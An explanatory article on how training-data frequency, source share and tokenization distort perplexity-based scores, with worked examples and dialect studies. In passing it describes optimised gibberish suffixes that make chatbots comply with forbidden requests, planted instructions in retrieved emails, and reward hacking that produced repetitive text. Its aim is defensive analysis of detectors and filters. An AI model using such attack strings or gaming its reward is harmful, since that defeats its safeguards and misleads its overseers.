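# How Training Data Frequency Distorts Likelihood-Based Safety Scores

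## What a likelihood score is and what it is used for

Given the beginning of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers train it on a very large collection of text until those probabilities predict real writing well. Chatbots generate text by repeatedly picking probable continuations. Anyone with access to the probabilities can also compute the probability the model assigns to an existing text, which is called a likelihood score. Engineers use likelihood scores to choose training documents, spot unfamiliar inputs, detect attacks and machine-written essays, and reward models during training.

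The score measures how well a text fits the patterns in the model's training data, not any of those things directly. Some words, passages and kinds of writing were far more common in that data than others, so a text can score badly because something is wrong with it or only because similar text was rare in the data.

### Tokens, log-likelihood and perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, short pieces from a fixed list that developers choose before training. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Words and Tokens* that words make a poor unit because some writing systems, such as Chinese and Thai, do not mark where words end, and because every language keeps gaining words, so a fixed list would always miss some. With smaller pieces, a model can spell out a word that never occurred in its training data.

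For each token in a text, the model gives a probability that depends on the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of the whole text. The product soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately, so, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *N-gram Language Models*, practitioners add logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ:

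log-likelihood = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so log-likelihoods are negative numbers, and a value closer to zero means a more probable text. Every extra token pushes the sum further down, which makes long texts look worse than short ones. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over tokens, and it also reverses the direction:

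perplexity = exp(−log-likelihood / n)

Low perplexity means the text was predictable to the model. For example, we can compare the sentence "The kettle is boiling." with a version that swaps in a rarer word, using invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Natural log | Token in second version | Probability | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | −2.303 | The | 0.1 | −2.303 |
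| kettle | 0.002 | −6.215 | samovar | 0.00002 | −10.820 |
| is | 0.25 | −1.386 | is | 0.25 | −1.386 |
| boiling | 0.2 | −1.609 | boiling | 0.2 | −1.609 |
| . | 0.5 | −0.693 | . | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| Log-likelihood | | −12.206 | | | −16.811 |

The first sentence has a perplexity of exp(12.206 / 5), or about 11.5. On average, the model was as uncertain at each step as if it had to choose among 11.5 equally likely tokens. The samovar sentence comes out at about 28.9. It is just as grammatical and just as likely to be true, and one uncommon noun has more than doubled its perplexity. (The example assumes that "samovar" is a single token. A real tokenizer might split it, which would change both the sum and the number of tokens in the average.)

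Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words and the test text "red red red red blue". A model trained on data in which the three colours were equally common gives the text a perplexity of 3. A second model, trained on data in which red was very common, assigns red a probability of 0.8 and gives the same text a perplexity of 1.89.

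Perplexities from two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. The score also depends on how the text is divided, because a model can process only a limited amount at once and long documents have to be scored in pieces. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives an example using GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time. Its perplexity on a standard test text is 19.44 when the text is cut into separate blocks, but 16.44 when the blocks overlap by half, which gives most tokens more preceding context. A cutoff such as "perplexity above 30" therefore means little unless the model and scoring procedure are specified.

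### Four uses

Each of the following uses involves a scoring model, whose likelihood serves as the score, and an intended property, which the score is supposed to measure.

Filtering training data for quality is the oldest of these practices among large-model developers. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) trained a small model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages, computed the perplexity of web pages under it, and sorted each language's pages into thirds. They took low perplexity, which meant a page was similar to Wikipedia, as a proxy for quality. They kept all three thirds, reasoning that some of the worst-scoring text could still be useful. Later pipelines discard text more readily. *LegalOne* (2026), which describes a family of models for Chinese legal reasoning, treats documents with a perplexity above 30 as likely to be noisy or a poor match for its purpose.

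Filters usually drop documents with low likelihood, but some also drop those with very high likelihood. *SynthCoder* (2025), which concerns models that complete computer code, discards the 5% of examples with the highest perplexity because they contain more errors, and the 5% with the lowest because the model has probably mastered them already. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that removes the documents farthest from the median in either direction. Such a rule can remove a harmless document for being too ordinary as well as for being too unusual.

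A second use is detecting out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs from a different distribution than the one the model was trained on. Low likelihood flags an input as unfamiliar, and the system might then decline to answer or hand the case to a person. Perplexity is a common baseline for this task. *AP-OOD* (2026) compares its own detector with the perplexity of a small open model on clinical text, Twitter posts, and other sources. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity as a graded scale of unfamiliarity, without flagging inputs, and justifies this by showing that perplexity correlates strongly with how often a statement's word sequences occur in the training corpus. That correlation supports using perplexity to measure unfamiliarity, but it would be a concern in a quality filter.

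Flagging suspicious text takes two forms, and they run in opposite directions. Some attacks on chatbots use an algorithm to search for a string of tokens that, added to a forbidden request, makes the model comply. The strings tend to read as gibberish, so low likelihood serves as the sign of attack. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested the basic filter. They set a threshold at the highest perplexity found among plain harmful requests with no attack string attached, and blocked anything above it. A second version scored the prompt in windows of ten tokens, so that a burst of gibberish could not hide inside a long and otherwise normal prompt. At Google DeepMind, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, applied the idea to emails that an AI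 assistant retrieves, where an outsider may have planted instructions. (They write of refusing text whose log-likelihood is above a threshold, but the rule makes sense only for the negative log-likelihood. Slips of sign are common in this literature.)

Detectors of machine-written text flag text with high likelihood. Models generate text by favouring probable tokens, and other models tend to assign high likelihood to the output too. The perplexity detectors in *Detecting the Machine* (2026) invert perplexity, so text with lower perplexity gets a higher score for machine authorship.

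The last use is in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those that earned more. Here high likelihood earns reward, though the property it is meant to measure varies. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026), a model writes out its reasoning and receives as its reward the log probability of a known reference answer given that reasoning. This score is a proxy for how useful the reasoning is, and it requires no separate program to check answers.

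Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, score the response itself by its average log-likelihood under the reference policy, the starting model from which training penalises departures. The score is meant to measure how well the response answers the request. Rewarding it directly produced repetitive text, so they give a bonus only when the score falls within a band and no reward at all when it exceeds the band's upper limit.

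The penalty for departing from the reference policy is a likelihood score. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) expresses it as a deduction at each token, proportional to the log of the ratio of the token's probability under the model in training to its probability under the reference policy. The less probable a token is under the reference policy, the larger the deduction. The penalty is meant to preserve the starting model's knowledge and discourage reward hacking, in which the model collects reward without doing what the designers wanted.

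### Two ways to grade a detector

Researchers usually use one of two figures to report how well a score separates two kinds of text. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a filter gives three attack prompts perplexities of 900, 400 and 60, and three harmless prompts 80, 50 and 20. The attack prompt has the higher perplexity in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank cases backwards.

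AUROC involves no threshold, but a working filter needs one. The filter's false positive rate, the share of harmless or genuine cases it wrongly flags, directly affects its users. With a threshold of 70, the filter above catches two attacks but also flags one of the three harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 33%. When a detector of machine-written text makes this error, it flags a human author's work as machine-written. Even a filter with a 1% false positive rate blocks 10,000 out of a million harmless prompts.

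The false positive rate also depends on which harmless cases the testers chose. *SelfGuard* (2026), a paper on a detector for attacks on models that handle both images and text, reports a rate of about 7% on harmless role-playing prompts and 18% on harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary. An average over a mixed pool would hide that gap. If the harmless prompt with a perplexity of 80 were an everyday question in Nigerian Pidgin, the average would hide that too.

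### Frequency as a confound

A confound is a factor that affects the score and is also associated with the property the score is meant to measure or with the groups being compared. Suppose a school times two classes over a mile to find out which is fitter, but one class runs on a flat track and the other runs up a hill. The difference in times then reflects the slope as well as any difference in fitness. If half of each class had run up the hill, the times would have been noisier but would not have favoured either class.

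How often a kind of text appears in the training data can affect its score even when the text contains no attack. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) points out that harmless technical documentation, multilingual text and specialist jargon can have high perplexity. An engineer's prompts may therefore score differently from a casual user's when neither is attacking anything. The effect may not always go in the same direction. In *Different Time, Different Language*, a study of detectors for machine-written Czech, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) note that a learner's limited vocabulary lowers perplexity while grammatical errors raise it, so the net effect can differ between languages.

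Each of the four uses requires knowing how much of the difference between two texts' scores reflects the intended property and how much reflects what was common in the scoring model's training data. In out-of-distribution detection, the intended property and training frequency overlap, since a dialect missing from the training data is in fact out of distribution. Repetition within a text can also make scores misleading, because a phrase repeated twenty times becomes easy to predict from its earlier occurrences, however rare it was in training.

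"Common in the training data" can mean several things. One is word frequency, also called unigram frequency, which is how often a word or token occurs regardless of context. The kettle and the samovar differ in this way. Seo and colleagues compute word frequency as the token's count divided by the count of all tokens. In a large English corpus, they found that words like "the" and "is" were the most frequent, ordinary nouns and verbs covered a wide middle range, and stray symbols and fragments of other languages were the least frequent.

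Exact passages can be frequent too. Many web pages contain the same cookie notices, menus and contact details, and Wenzek and colleagues found that duplicated paragraphs made up 70% of the text in their web data before they removed the copies. Repetition in training can make a passage highly predictable even when its individual words are rare. The words in the placeholder text that begins "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet" hardly occur elsewhere in English pages, but designers have pasted the text into so many of them that a model can often continue it word for word. Jurafsky and Martin warn that, for the same reason, a test sentence that was already in the training data receives an artificially high probability.

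Source frequency is the share of the training data that came from one recognisable origin, such as a type of website, a language or a dialect. It can affect the scores of sentences that nobody has written before. Wenzek and colleagues noticed that valid blog comments and specialist forum posts landed in their worst-scoring third because the vocabulary was so unlike Wikipedia's. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of African American English, with words such as "finna", which marks the immediate future, and spellings such as "den" for "then". A table of word counts would show only part of that difference. In "she be working", which in African American English describes something she does habitually, all three words are common in English, but the sequence is rare in data that is mostly standard written prose. Deleting duplicate passages would not help, because it can leave the dialect's share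 of the data as small as before.

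## How the frequency of words and sources enters the score

Replacing "kettle" with "samovar" lowered the log-likelihood of a five-token sentence by 4.6. A short calculation shows how much of such a drop comes from the word's rarity and how much comes from its fit with the sentence. Source frequency needs a separate calculation.

### Word frequency in the score of every token

Let p(token) stand for a token's word frequency, expressed as a probability. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the token's probability in a particular context with that baseline:

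PMI(token, context) = log p(token | context) − log p(token)

PMI is positive if the context makes the token likelier than usual, negative if it makes the token less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. Moving one term across gives

log p(token | context) = log p(token) + PMI(token, context)

This identity holds for every model and every text because it only rearranges a definition. Summing it over all the tokens splits every log-likelihood into a sum of log word frequencies and a sum of PMIs. If "samovar" is 100 times rarer than "kettle" in the model's training data, and the rest of the sentence supports both words equally well, then their PMIs are equal and "samovar" scores lower by log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), because of its frequency alone.

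The identity is exact only if both probabilities come from the same model. *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (Hopton, Re and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when they don't. It uses a multilingual model called mGPT to compare "salt" and "coriander" as the next word after "The soup was seasoned with". It takes the word frequencies first from wordfreq, a standard package, and then from an estimate by mGPT itself. The figures below are negative log probabilities, apparently in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats), so higher means less probable.

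| | salt | coriander | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In context (mGPT) | 2.96 | 8.58 | 5.62 |
| Regardless of context (wordfreq) | 14.62 | 20.10 | 5.48 |
| PMI using wordfreq | 11.66 | 11.52 | −0.14 |
| Regardless of context (mGPT) | 19.63 | 31.52 | 11.89 |
| PMI using mGPT | 16.67 | 22.94 | 6.27 |

With the wordfreq figures, word frequency explains nearly all of the gap between coriander and salt, and the soup context seems to affect both words about equally. With mGPT's own frequencies, coriander is far rarer, and the context raises its probability much more than that of salt. Using wordfreq to remove the effect of word frequency from mGPT's scores would therefore remove less than half of that effect.

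But a model's own word frequencies are hard to obtain. Hopton and colleagues first counted words in text generated by mGPT, but ten million samples still missed some of the words they needed in each of eleven languages, including more than half of the Finnish words. Their better method adds up the probability that mGPT gives a word at each position in the samples, even where the word doesn't appear.

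In the identity, a high PMI can offset a word's low frequency, so rarity does not lower the score by a fixed amount. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, PMI can be at most −log p(token), which cancels the frequency term completely. For example, the third "samovar" in an article about samovars may be almost certain. How much of the frequency term remains in practice depends on how well the model uses context.

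Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, measured how closely a word's score tracks its rarity in Pythia, a family of openly available models in eight sizes trained on the same data. They scored 15,155 English words used metaphorically, each in its own sentence, and correlated the negative log probabilities with the rarity of the words. The rank correlation was between 0.40 and 0.61, and was lower in larger models. They also tracked the smallest model through training, where the correlation reached 0.95 after only 128 steps and then settled at about 0.60. This suggests that the model learned word frequencies first and how to use context later.

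Their study also shows how word frequency can be mistaken for metaphor novelty. People had rated how novel each metaphor was, and the smallest model's scores agreed with those ratings best at that same early step, with a correlation of 0.62. By the end of training, the correlation had dropped to 0.45. Word frequency alone correlated more strongly with the ratings, at 0.63 when counted in Pythia's training data and 0.66 when taken from wordfreq. A researcher who chose the checkpoint that best matched human ratings would have chosen the one whose scores most closely tracked word frequency.

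Word frequency also partly reflects a corpus's sources. In a corpus with several languages, a word's overall frequency is roughly its frequency within its own language multiplied by that language's share of the corpus. According to wordfreq, about one English word in 19 is "the", but mGPT's estimated probability for "The" is about one in 67,000. Hopton and colleagues found that mGPT's samples leaned towards Hebrew, Greek and Russian, which is probably part of the reason. Seo and colleagues saw a similar effect with their filter, which uses word frequency and no context. When they added Chinese Wikipedia text equal to 1% of the size of an English corpus, the filter classed nearly all of it as noise. As they added more, the filter began to accept it, although the quality of the Chinese text had not changed.

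### What a small share costs under an ideal model

A dialect that shares its vocabulary with the standard language needs a calculation that does not rely on word counts. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) describes a training corpus as a weighted mixture of domains, and the same description works for dialects or websites. Let πₛ be the source frequency of source s, and let pₛ(x) be the probability of text x among texts from that source. The probability of drawing x from the whole corpus is then

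p(x) = π₁p₁(x) + π₂p₂(x) + … + πₖpₖ(x)

An ideal model would have learned p exactly. None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them, and p(x) ≥ πₛpₛ(x). Taking negative logarithms gives

−log p(x) ≤ −log pₛ(x) + log(1/πₛ)

The left side is the text's negative log-likelihood under the ideal model. The right side is its negative log-likelihood under a specialist model that covers only source s, plus log(1/πₛ), the most that the source's rarity can add. We can call this extra term the source prior. It is added once for the whole text, so it does not grow with length. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the same bound for mixtures of any finite or countable set of distributions.

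A source that makes up 0.1% of the corpus has a source prior of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Spread over 500 tokens, this adds 0.014 nats per token, which raises perplexity by 1.4%. Over 20 tokens, it adds 0.35 nats per token, which raises perplexity by 41%. Making the source ten times rarer adds only another 2.3 nats to the total.

The extra penalty can be smaller than the bound because the source of a text is not always clear from its wording. The exact penalty is log(P(s | x)/πₛ), where P(s | x) is the probability that text x came from source s. If a sentence is equally likely in every source, this probability equals πₛ and the extra penalty is zero. When the wording clearly identifies s as the source, the probability is close to 1 and the penalty is close to its maximum, log(1/πₛ).

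Most of the penalty falls on the first few distinctive words. Suppose the corpus contains only standard English and a dialect with a share of 0.1%, and each of the first three words of a dialect text is 50 times as probable in the dialect as in standard English. The probability that the text is in the dialect rises from 0.1% to 4.8% after one word, 71% after two and 99% after three. The ideal model's loss on these three words is 3.9, 2.7 and 0.3 nats higher than the specialist's. After that, it predicts the text almost as well as the specialist does.

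The procedure for scoring therefore matters as well as the length. If a filter cuts a long text into pieces and scores each piece without the preceding text, every piece incurs the charge again. With windows of ten tokens, such as the ones Jain and colleagues used to find attack strings, 6.9 nats would come to 0.69 per token and double the perplexity of a window. (Giving the model the earlier text as context while it scores the window avoids this.)

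### What a real model adds

Real models learn some sources better than others. If q is the probability that a real model assigns, the cost of a text from source s splits exactly into three parts:

−log q(x) = −log pₛ(x) + log(pₛ(x)/p(x)) + log(p(x)/q(x))

The first part is the loss a perfect specialist would have on the text, which reflects how predictable the source is. The second is the penalty from the previous calculation, which cannot exceed the source prior. The third is the estimation gap, the extra loss from the real model's errors compared with an ideal model of the same corpus. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with two parts. It splits a model's average loss into the entropy of the data, which no model can get below, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true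 ones.

Unlike the source prior, the estimation gap can recur at every token. A model trained on little text in a dialect may mispredict its verb forms as badly on the last page as on the first. A hypothetical gap averaging 0.3 nats per token would add 150 nats over 500 tokens.

| Length in tokens | Source prior at a 0.1% share (nats) | Estimation gap at 0.3 per token (nats) | Gap as a share of the extra cost |
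|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.9 | 6 | 47% |
| 100 | 6.9 | 30 | 81% |
| 500 | 6.9 | 150 | 96% |

The two effects are equal at about 23 tokens. In a short chat message both may matter, but in a web page or an essay nearly all of the penalty for being rare comes from how badly the model learned the source.

An experiment on languages suggests that 0.3 is a reasonable order of magnitude. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024) trained more than 100 models on different mixtures of 23 languages, grouped into five families. Within each family, the average loss per token followed L = L*·p^(−γ), where p is the family's share of the training data, L* is the loss when p = 1, and γ describes how quickly the loss rises as the share falls. For the Germanic languages, in models of 397 million parameters, L* was 2.829 and γ was 0.068. Cutting their share from all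 of the data to a quarter therefore raises the loss by 0.28 per token, from 2.83 to 3.11. The source prior at a quarter share is only log 4, or 1.4 nats, for a whole text, which is 0.003 per token over 500 tokens, so practically all of the increase must be estimation gap.

Extending the same curve to a share of 0.1% would give an increase of 1.7 per token, but that figure is a guess, because He and colleagues fitted the curve to shares of a quarter and above. It would also be a poor guide to an English dialect, because a model can learn much of the dialect from other English text. When He and colleagues split the languages of India into two groups, the loss on one group similarly fell as the other group's share grew. They found almost no such effect between language families, and their formula assumes there is none. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) disputes this assumption, reporting that two models of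 the same size, trained on the same amount of data in mixtures of Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, had significantly different losses on Chinese. A source's own share is therefore not enough to predict its estimation gap.

The total amount of training in these comparisons stayed the same, so a family with a smaller share also had fewer tokens for the model to learn from. Longer training does not always close this gap. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text in varying proportions. A model of 70 million parameters could recall almost none of the facts when the biographies made up a quarter of the data or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At a share of 20%, recall stayed near zero even when they trained the model 16 times as long, so that each biography appeared about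 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever lowers the overall loss most. If a source makes up too small a share of the training data, using the capacity for other sources lowers the loss more, however many times the model sees that source. Larger models have a lower threshold. Arbitrary facts about invented people are an extreme case, since nothing else in the corpus helps a model learn them, and a dialect probably would not show such a sharp cutoff. Still, the result means that the number of dialect documents a model has seen is not a reliable measure of how well it has learned the dialect.

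Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single dataset. They sorted facts into four classes by frequency and trained models of increasing size. Small models learned only the most frequent class, and larger models also learned rarer ones. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, combine the competition for capacity with a second mechanism. Even a skill within the model's capacity has a higher loss if the model has seen few examples of it. They assume that domains share their most common skills, such as basic grammar, and differ in the rare ones. With these assumptions, they predicted losses on different mixtures more accurately than earlier formulas did. If dialects work the same way, the estimation gap should be concentrated in the constructions and spellings that set a dialect apart, and ordinary words in the same text should score almost normally.

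### Differences that have nothing to do with the source's share

Some sources are easier to predict than others. Weather reports repeat a small set of phrases, while gossip between friends is full of names and changes of subject. Even with a perfect model for each source, gossip would have a higher perplexity, and increasing its share of the training data could not remove that difference.

The number of tokens also affects the score. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) points out that most modern models assign probabilities to sequences of tokens, not directly to strings of characters. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of "building", which may be a single token, while "buildin'" splits into "build", "in" and an apostrophe. Suppose the negative log-likelihood is 6 nats for "building" and 9 nats in total for "buildin'". The dialect spelling is less probable, so it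 lowers the total log-likelihood by 3 nats more. But it averages 3 nats per token against 6 for the standard spelling, so it gets a better score when the score averages over tokens. Dividing by the number of words or characters instead avoids this reversal.

Yang found that African American English takes slightly more tokens per word than Standard American English, by 0.07 on average, while Indian and Singaporean English versions of the same texts take fewer tokens than the standard versions. Tokenization can reflect frequency because developers build a tokenizer from a corpus, and common strings get their own tokens. That corpus may have a different mixture from the scoring model's training data.

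He and colleagues show how large these differences can be. When a single language family made up the entire training set, the loss per token was 2.83 for Germanic languages and 0.64 for Indian languages, or perplexities of about 17 and 1.9. Source frequency was 100% in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Tokenization probably explains much of it, since a tokenizer designed mainly around English tends to break Indian scripts into many small pieces, each easy to predict from the one before. On their fitted curve, Indian languages would still have a perplexity of about 2.1 with a quarter of the training data. Someone who took low perplexity as a sign of a large training share would conclude that the model had seen far more text in Indian languages than in Germanic ones.

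| Part of the score | How it grows with length | Whether it depends on the source's training share |
|---|---|---|
| Source prior | Same total for any length | Yes, at most log(1/πₛ) |
| Estimation gap | Can add to the cost of every token | Usually, but related sources and model size also affect it |
| Intrinsic predictability | Adds to the cost of every token | No |
| Tokenization | Changes the number of tokens in the average | Only through the corpus behind the tokenizer |

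A perplexity gap between two dialects therefore does not prove a frequency effect. Suppose a model gives a sample of one dialect a perplexity of 20 and a sample of another 30, a difference of 0.41 nats per token. If the second dialect makes up 0.1% of the training data and the texts are 500 tokens long, the source prior can explain at most 0.014 nats per token of that difference. The rest could be estimation gap, but it could also arise because one sample came from newspapers and the other from social media, or because the tokenizer divides their words differently. Telling these explanations apart requires texts with the same content, and ideally models trained with different shares of the dialect.

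### Why comparing matched sentences helps

Linguists face a similar problem when they use likelihood to test whether a model has learned grammar. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue that we shouldn't expect a single probability threshold to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, even for a model that knows the grammar, because a sentence's probability also depends on how often people say that sort of thing. They are responding to others who have argued that such a threshold would exist if probability reflected grammar, and that needing to compare sentences in pairs is already a sign that models differ from people.

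In their model, a speaker first chooses a message m and then expresses it either correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence adds up all the ways of arriving at it:

P(sentence) = Σ P(sentence | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

The sum runs over all messages and both values of g. A "message" here includes its wording as well as its meaning, so "kettle" and "samovar" belong to different messages, and the difference in their frequency is part of P(m).

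Hu and colleagues then make some simplifying assumptions. Each message has exactly one correct expression, errors are rare and have a roughly constant probability ε, and sentences with an error stay close to the correct version. For a correct sentence and a version of it with one error, this gives approximately

log P(correct) ≈ log P(m)

log P(incorrect) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

where A is another roughly constant factor, which depends on how many different errors are possible and how common the neighbouring messages are. Subtracting the second line from the first removes log P(m), leaving only the cost of the error. Between sentences with different messages, nothing cancels, and a common message can outweigh a mistake. GPT-2 gave the incorrect "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom have reason to write about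 several moons.

Hu and colleagues tested these ideas on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The log probabilities of the correct and incorrect versions in each pair were strongly correlated, as expected if both depend on the same message. The correlation was generally weaker when the two sentences differed more in meaning. In a smaller set of pairs with human ratings, larger differences in log probability tended to go with larger differences in how acceptable people found the sentences.

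The models gave the correct sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. When Hu and colleagues pooled the English sentences and ignored the pairing, the AUROC never exceeded 0.75. They tried five versions of the score, including SLOR, which subtracts word frequency and divides by length. Adjusting for length helped somewhat, but subtracting word frequency could not correct for the other reasons some messages are more common than others.

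AUROC compares a correct sentence with a random incorrect one, while pair accuracy compares it with its own incorrect version. Suppose that an error lowers a sentence's log probability by 5 nats on average, and that log P(m) varies between messages with a standard deviation of 10 nats. For two random sentences, the difference in log P(m) has a standard deviation of about 14 nats, and if it follows a bell curve, the correct sentence scores higher only 64% of the time. Within a pair, that difference disappears. Even if imperfect matching leaves a difference with a standard deviation of 5 nats, the correct sentence scores higher 84% of the time.

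The gap between 80% and 0.75 is modest, but most of the pooled sentences came from pairs, so the correct and incorrect groups contained much the same messages. The messages therefore added noise but did not confound the comparison. Subject and style could well be confounds in a filter whose harmless prompts come mostly from engineers and whose attacks come from copied templates.

Comparing a matched pair of texts removes only the effects that the two texts share. For example, "She be working" means nearly the same thing as the standard "She is usually working", so most of the effect of meaning would cancel. The difference in scores would still include the source prior, the estimation gap, tokenization and any difference in how predictable the two constructions are. A matched pair can therefore show that a score depends on dialect, but measuring how much of that dependence comes from frequency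 would require retraining the model with a different share of the dialect in its data and scoring the same pair again.

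## How far scores follow dialect, word frequency and species when content is matched

Most researchers do only the easier half of that experiment. They use existing models to score texts that differ in dialect or vocabulary but otherwise match as closely as possible. This shows how far the score moves, but the researchers seldom know what share of the training data each kind of text made up, so they have to infer how much of the movement comes from frequency. Protein researchers have also given a model extra data from an under-represented source and measured what changed.

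### Dialects of English

Yang compared standard and dialect English in three collections of matched texts. The first pairs tweets in African American English with versions that people rewrote in Standard American English. The second pairs standard English passages from a question-answering dataset with versions that a rule-based program converted into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. The third contains 1,200 reasoning problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each written in both standard and African American English.

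Yang used a separate model to check that the tweets and passages kept their meaning when rewritten or converted. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical lists have a similarity of 1. Similarity averaged 0.92 between the tweets and their rewrites and more than 0.98 between the passages and their rule-based versions, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts.

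On the reasoning problems, nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families had higher predictive entropy on the African American version in 93% of pairs. Predictive entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token before seeing it. A likelihood score instead sums the surprisal, or negative log probability, of the tokens that actually follow. Suppose that after "they" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.97 and three other words, including "be", 0.01 each. The entropy is only 0.17 nats, but if the next word is "be", its surprisal is 4.6 nats. A text can therefore have low entropy and still get a very poor likelihood score, so we cannot infer from the 93% figure how a perplexity filter would treat the dialect.

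Yang also measured surprisal directly in the base versions of nine models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Every model had higher average surprisal on the African American problems, by between 0.47 and 0.66 nats per token. The average gap of 0.56 nats makes perplexity about 1.75 times as high.

In a separate test on the same problems, the dialect raised next-token entropy by 0.29 nats. If a model's probabilities were exactly right for a kind of text, its average surprisal on that text would equal its average entropy. The surprisal gap was about twice the entropy gap, which suggests that the models' uncertainty rose on dialect, but by less than it should have. This comparison is rough because the entropy figure comes from the instruction-tuned versions.

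The table below gives the ratio of each version's perplexity to that of its matching standard text, as a median across models. It includes translations and deliberately damaged text, which Yang used for comparison.

| Version | Question-answering passages | Tweets | Reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 3.13 | 2.89 | 1.65 |
| Singaporean English | 4.92 | – | – |
| Indian English | 3.99 | – | – |
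| Appalachian English | 2.10 | – | – |
| Chicano English | 1.46 | – | – |
| 5% of characters replaced | 3.08 | 2.33 | 1.36 |
| 15% of characters deleted | 12.53 | 9.64 | 2.06 |
| Alternating capital letters | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| French translation | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Khmer translation | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

African American English had the higher perplexity in at least 92% of pairs in every collection, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the texts. Deleting 15% of the characters multiplied perplexity by more than 12 in the question-answering passages but only doubled it in the reasoning problems. A dialect gap measured on one kind of text therefore doesn't reliably predict the gap on another. The ratios for Singaporean and Indian English are especially uncertain, because the program may have put more dialect features into a passage than a real speaker would.

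The last three rows show that perplexity can be a misleading measure of frequency. Khmer is surely far rarer than English in these models' training data, yet the Khmer translations of the question-answering passages had about a quarter of the perplexity of the English versions. Writing English in alternating capitals also lowered perplexity. Tokenization is the likely reason in both cases, as it was for the low perplexities of Indian languages.

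### What could cause the English gap

The source prior can account for only a small part of the 0.56 nats. Even if only one training text in a million had been in African American English, the source prior would add at most 13.8 nats to a whole text, or 0.14 nats per token in a 100-token problem. The rest must come from the estimation gap, tokenization, or the dialect versions being inherently harder to predict.

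The frequency of exact passages in the training data may also have contributed. The standard reasoning problems come from public benchmarks, and the models may have seen some of them word for word. Most of the dialect versions appeared later, so the models are less likely to have memorised them. Yang replaced the function names in the programming problems to limit memorisation.

The tweets offer a partial check on the effect of memorisation, because the dialect versions came first and researchers collected the standard rewrites afterwards. Memorisation would lower the perplexity of the dialect versions, yet it was still nearly three times as high as that of the rewrites. But people who rewrite tweets may also fix abbreviations and misspellings unrelated to dialect, which would widen the gap.

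To test the effect of tokenization, Yang fed the models the reasoning problems one character at a time. Entropy was again higher on the African American version in 93% of pairs. Yang writes in the introduction that the entropy gap narrowed with characters, but in the detailed results it grew in some models and shrank in others. The way words are split into tokens at scoring time therefore cannot fully explain the gap. Tokenization could still have affected what the models learned, because they were trained on ordinary tokens. Yang also measured only entropy and answer accuracy, not surprisal, so the test doesn't show how much of the perplexity gap would remain.

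Yang also compared what the models would learn from the standard and dialect versions of each reasoning problem. When a model trains on a text, it computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its internal weights to make the text more probable. Yang computed the gradient for each version, without adjusting the weights, and measured the similarity of their directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The two versions of a problem had an average similarity of 0.35, while two different problems in standard English had 0.57. Deleting 15% of the characters from a standard problem gave 0.36, about the same as changing the dialect.

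So the form of the text affected the gradient more than its subject did. However, the different standard problems came from the same benchmark, and similar formatting may have made their gradients more alike. The gradient similarity between the two dialects is also well above zero, so a small training step on standard English should still improve predictions on the dialect, but less than on other standard text. This fits the idea that a model learns much of a dialect from the rest of the language and does worst on the dialect's distinctive features.

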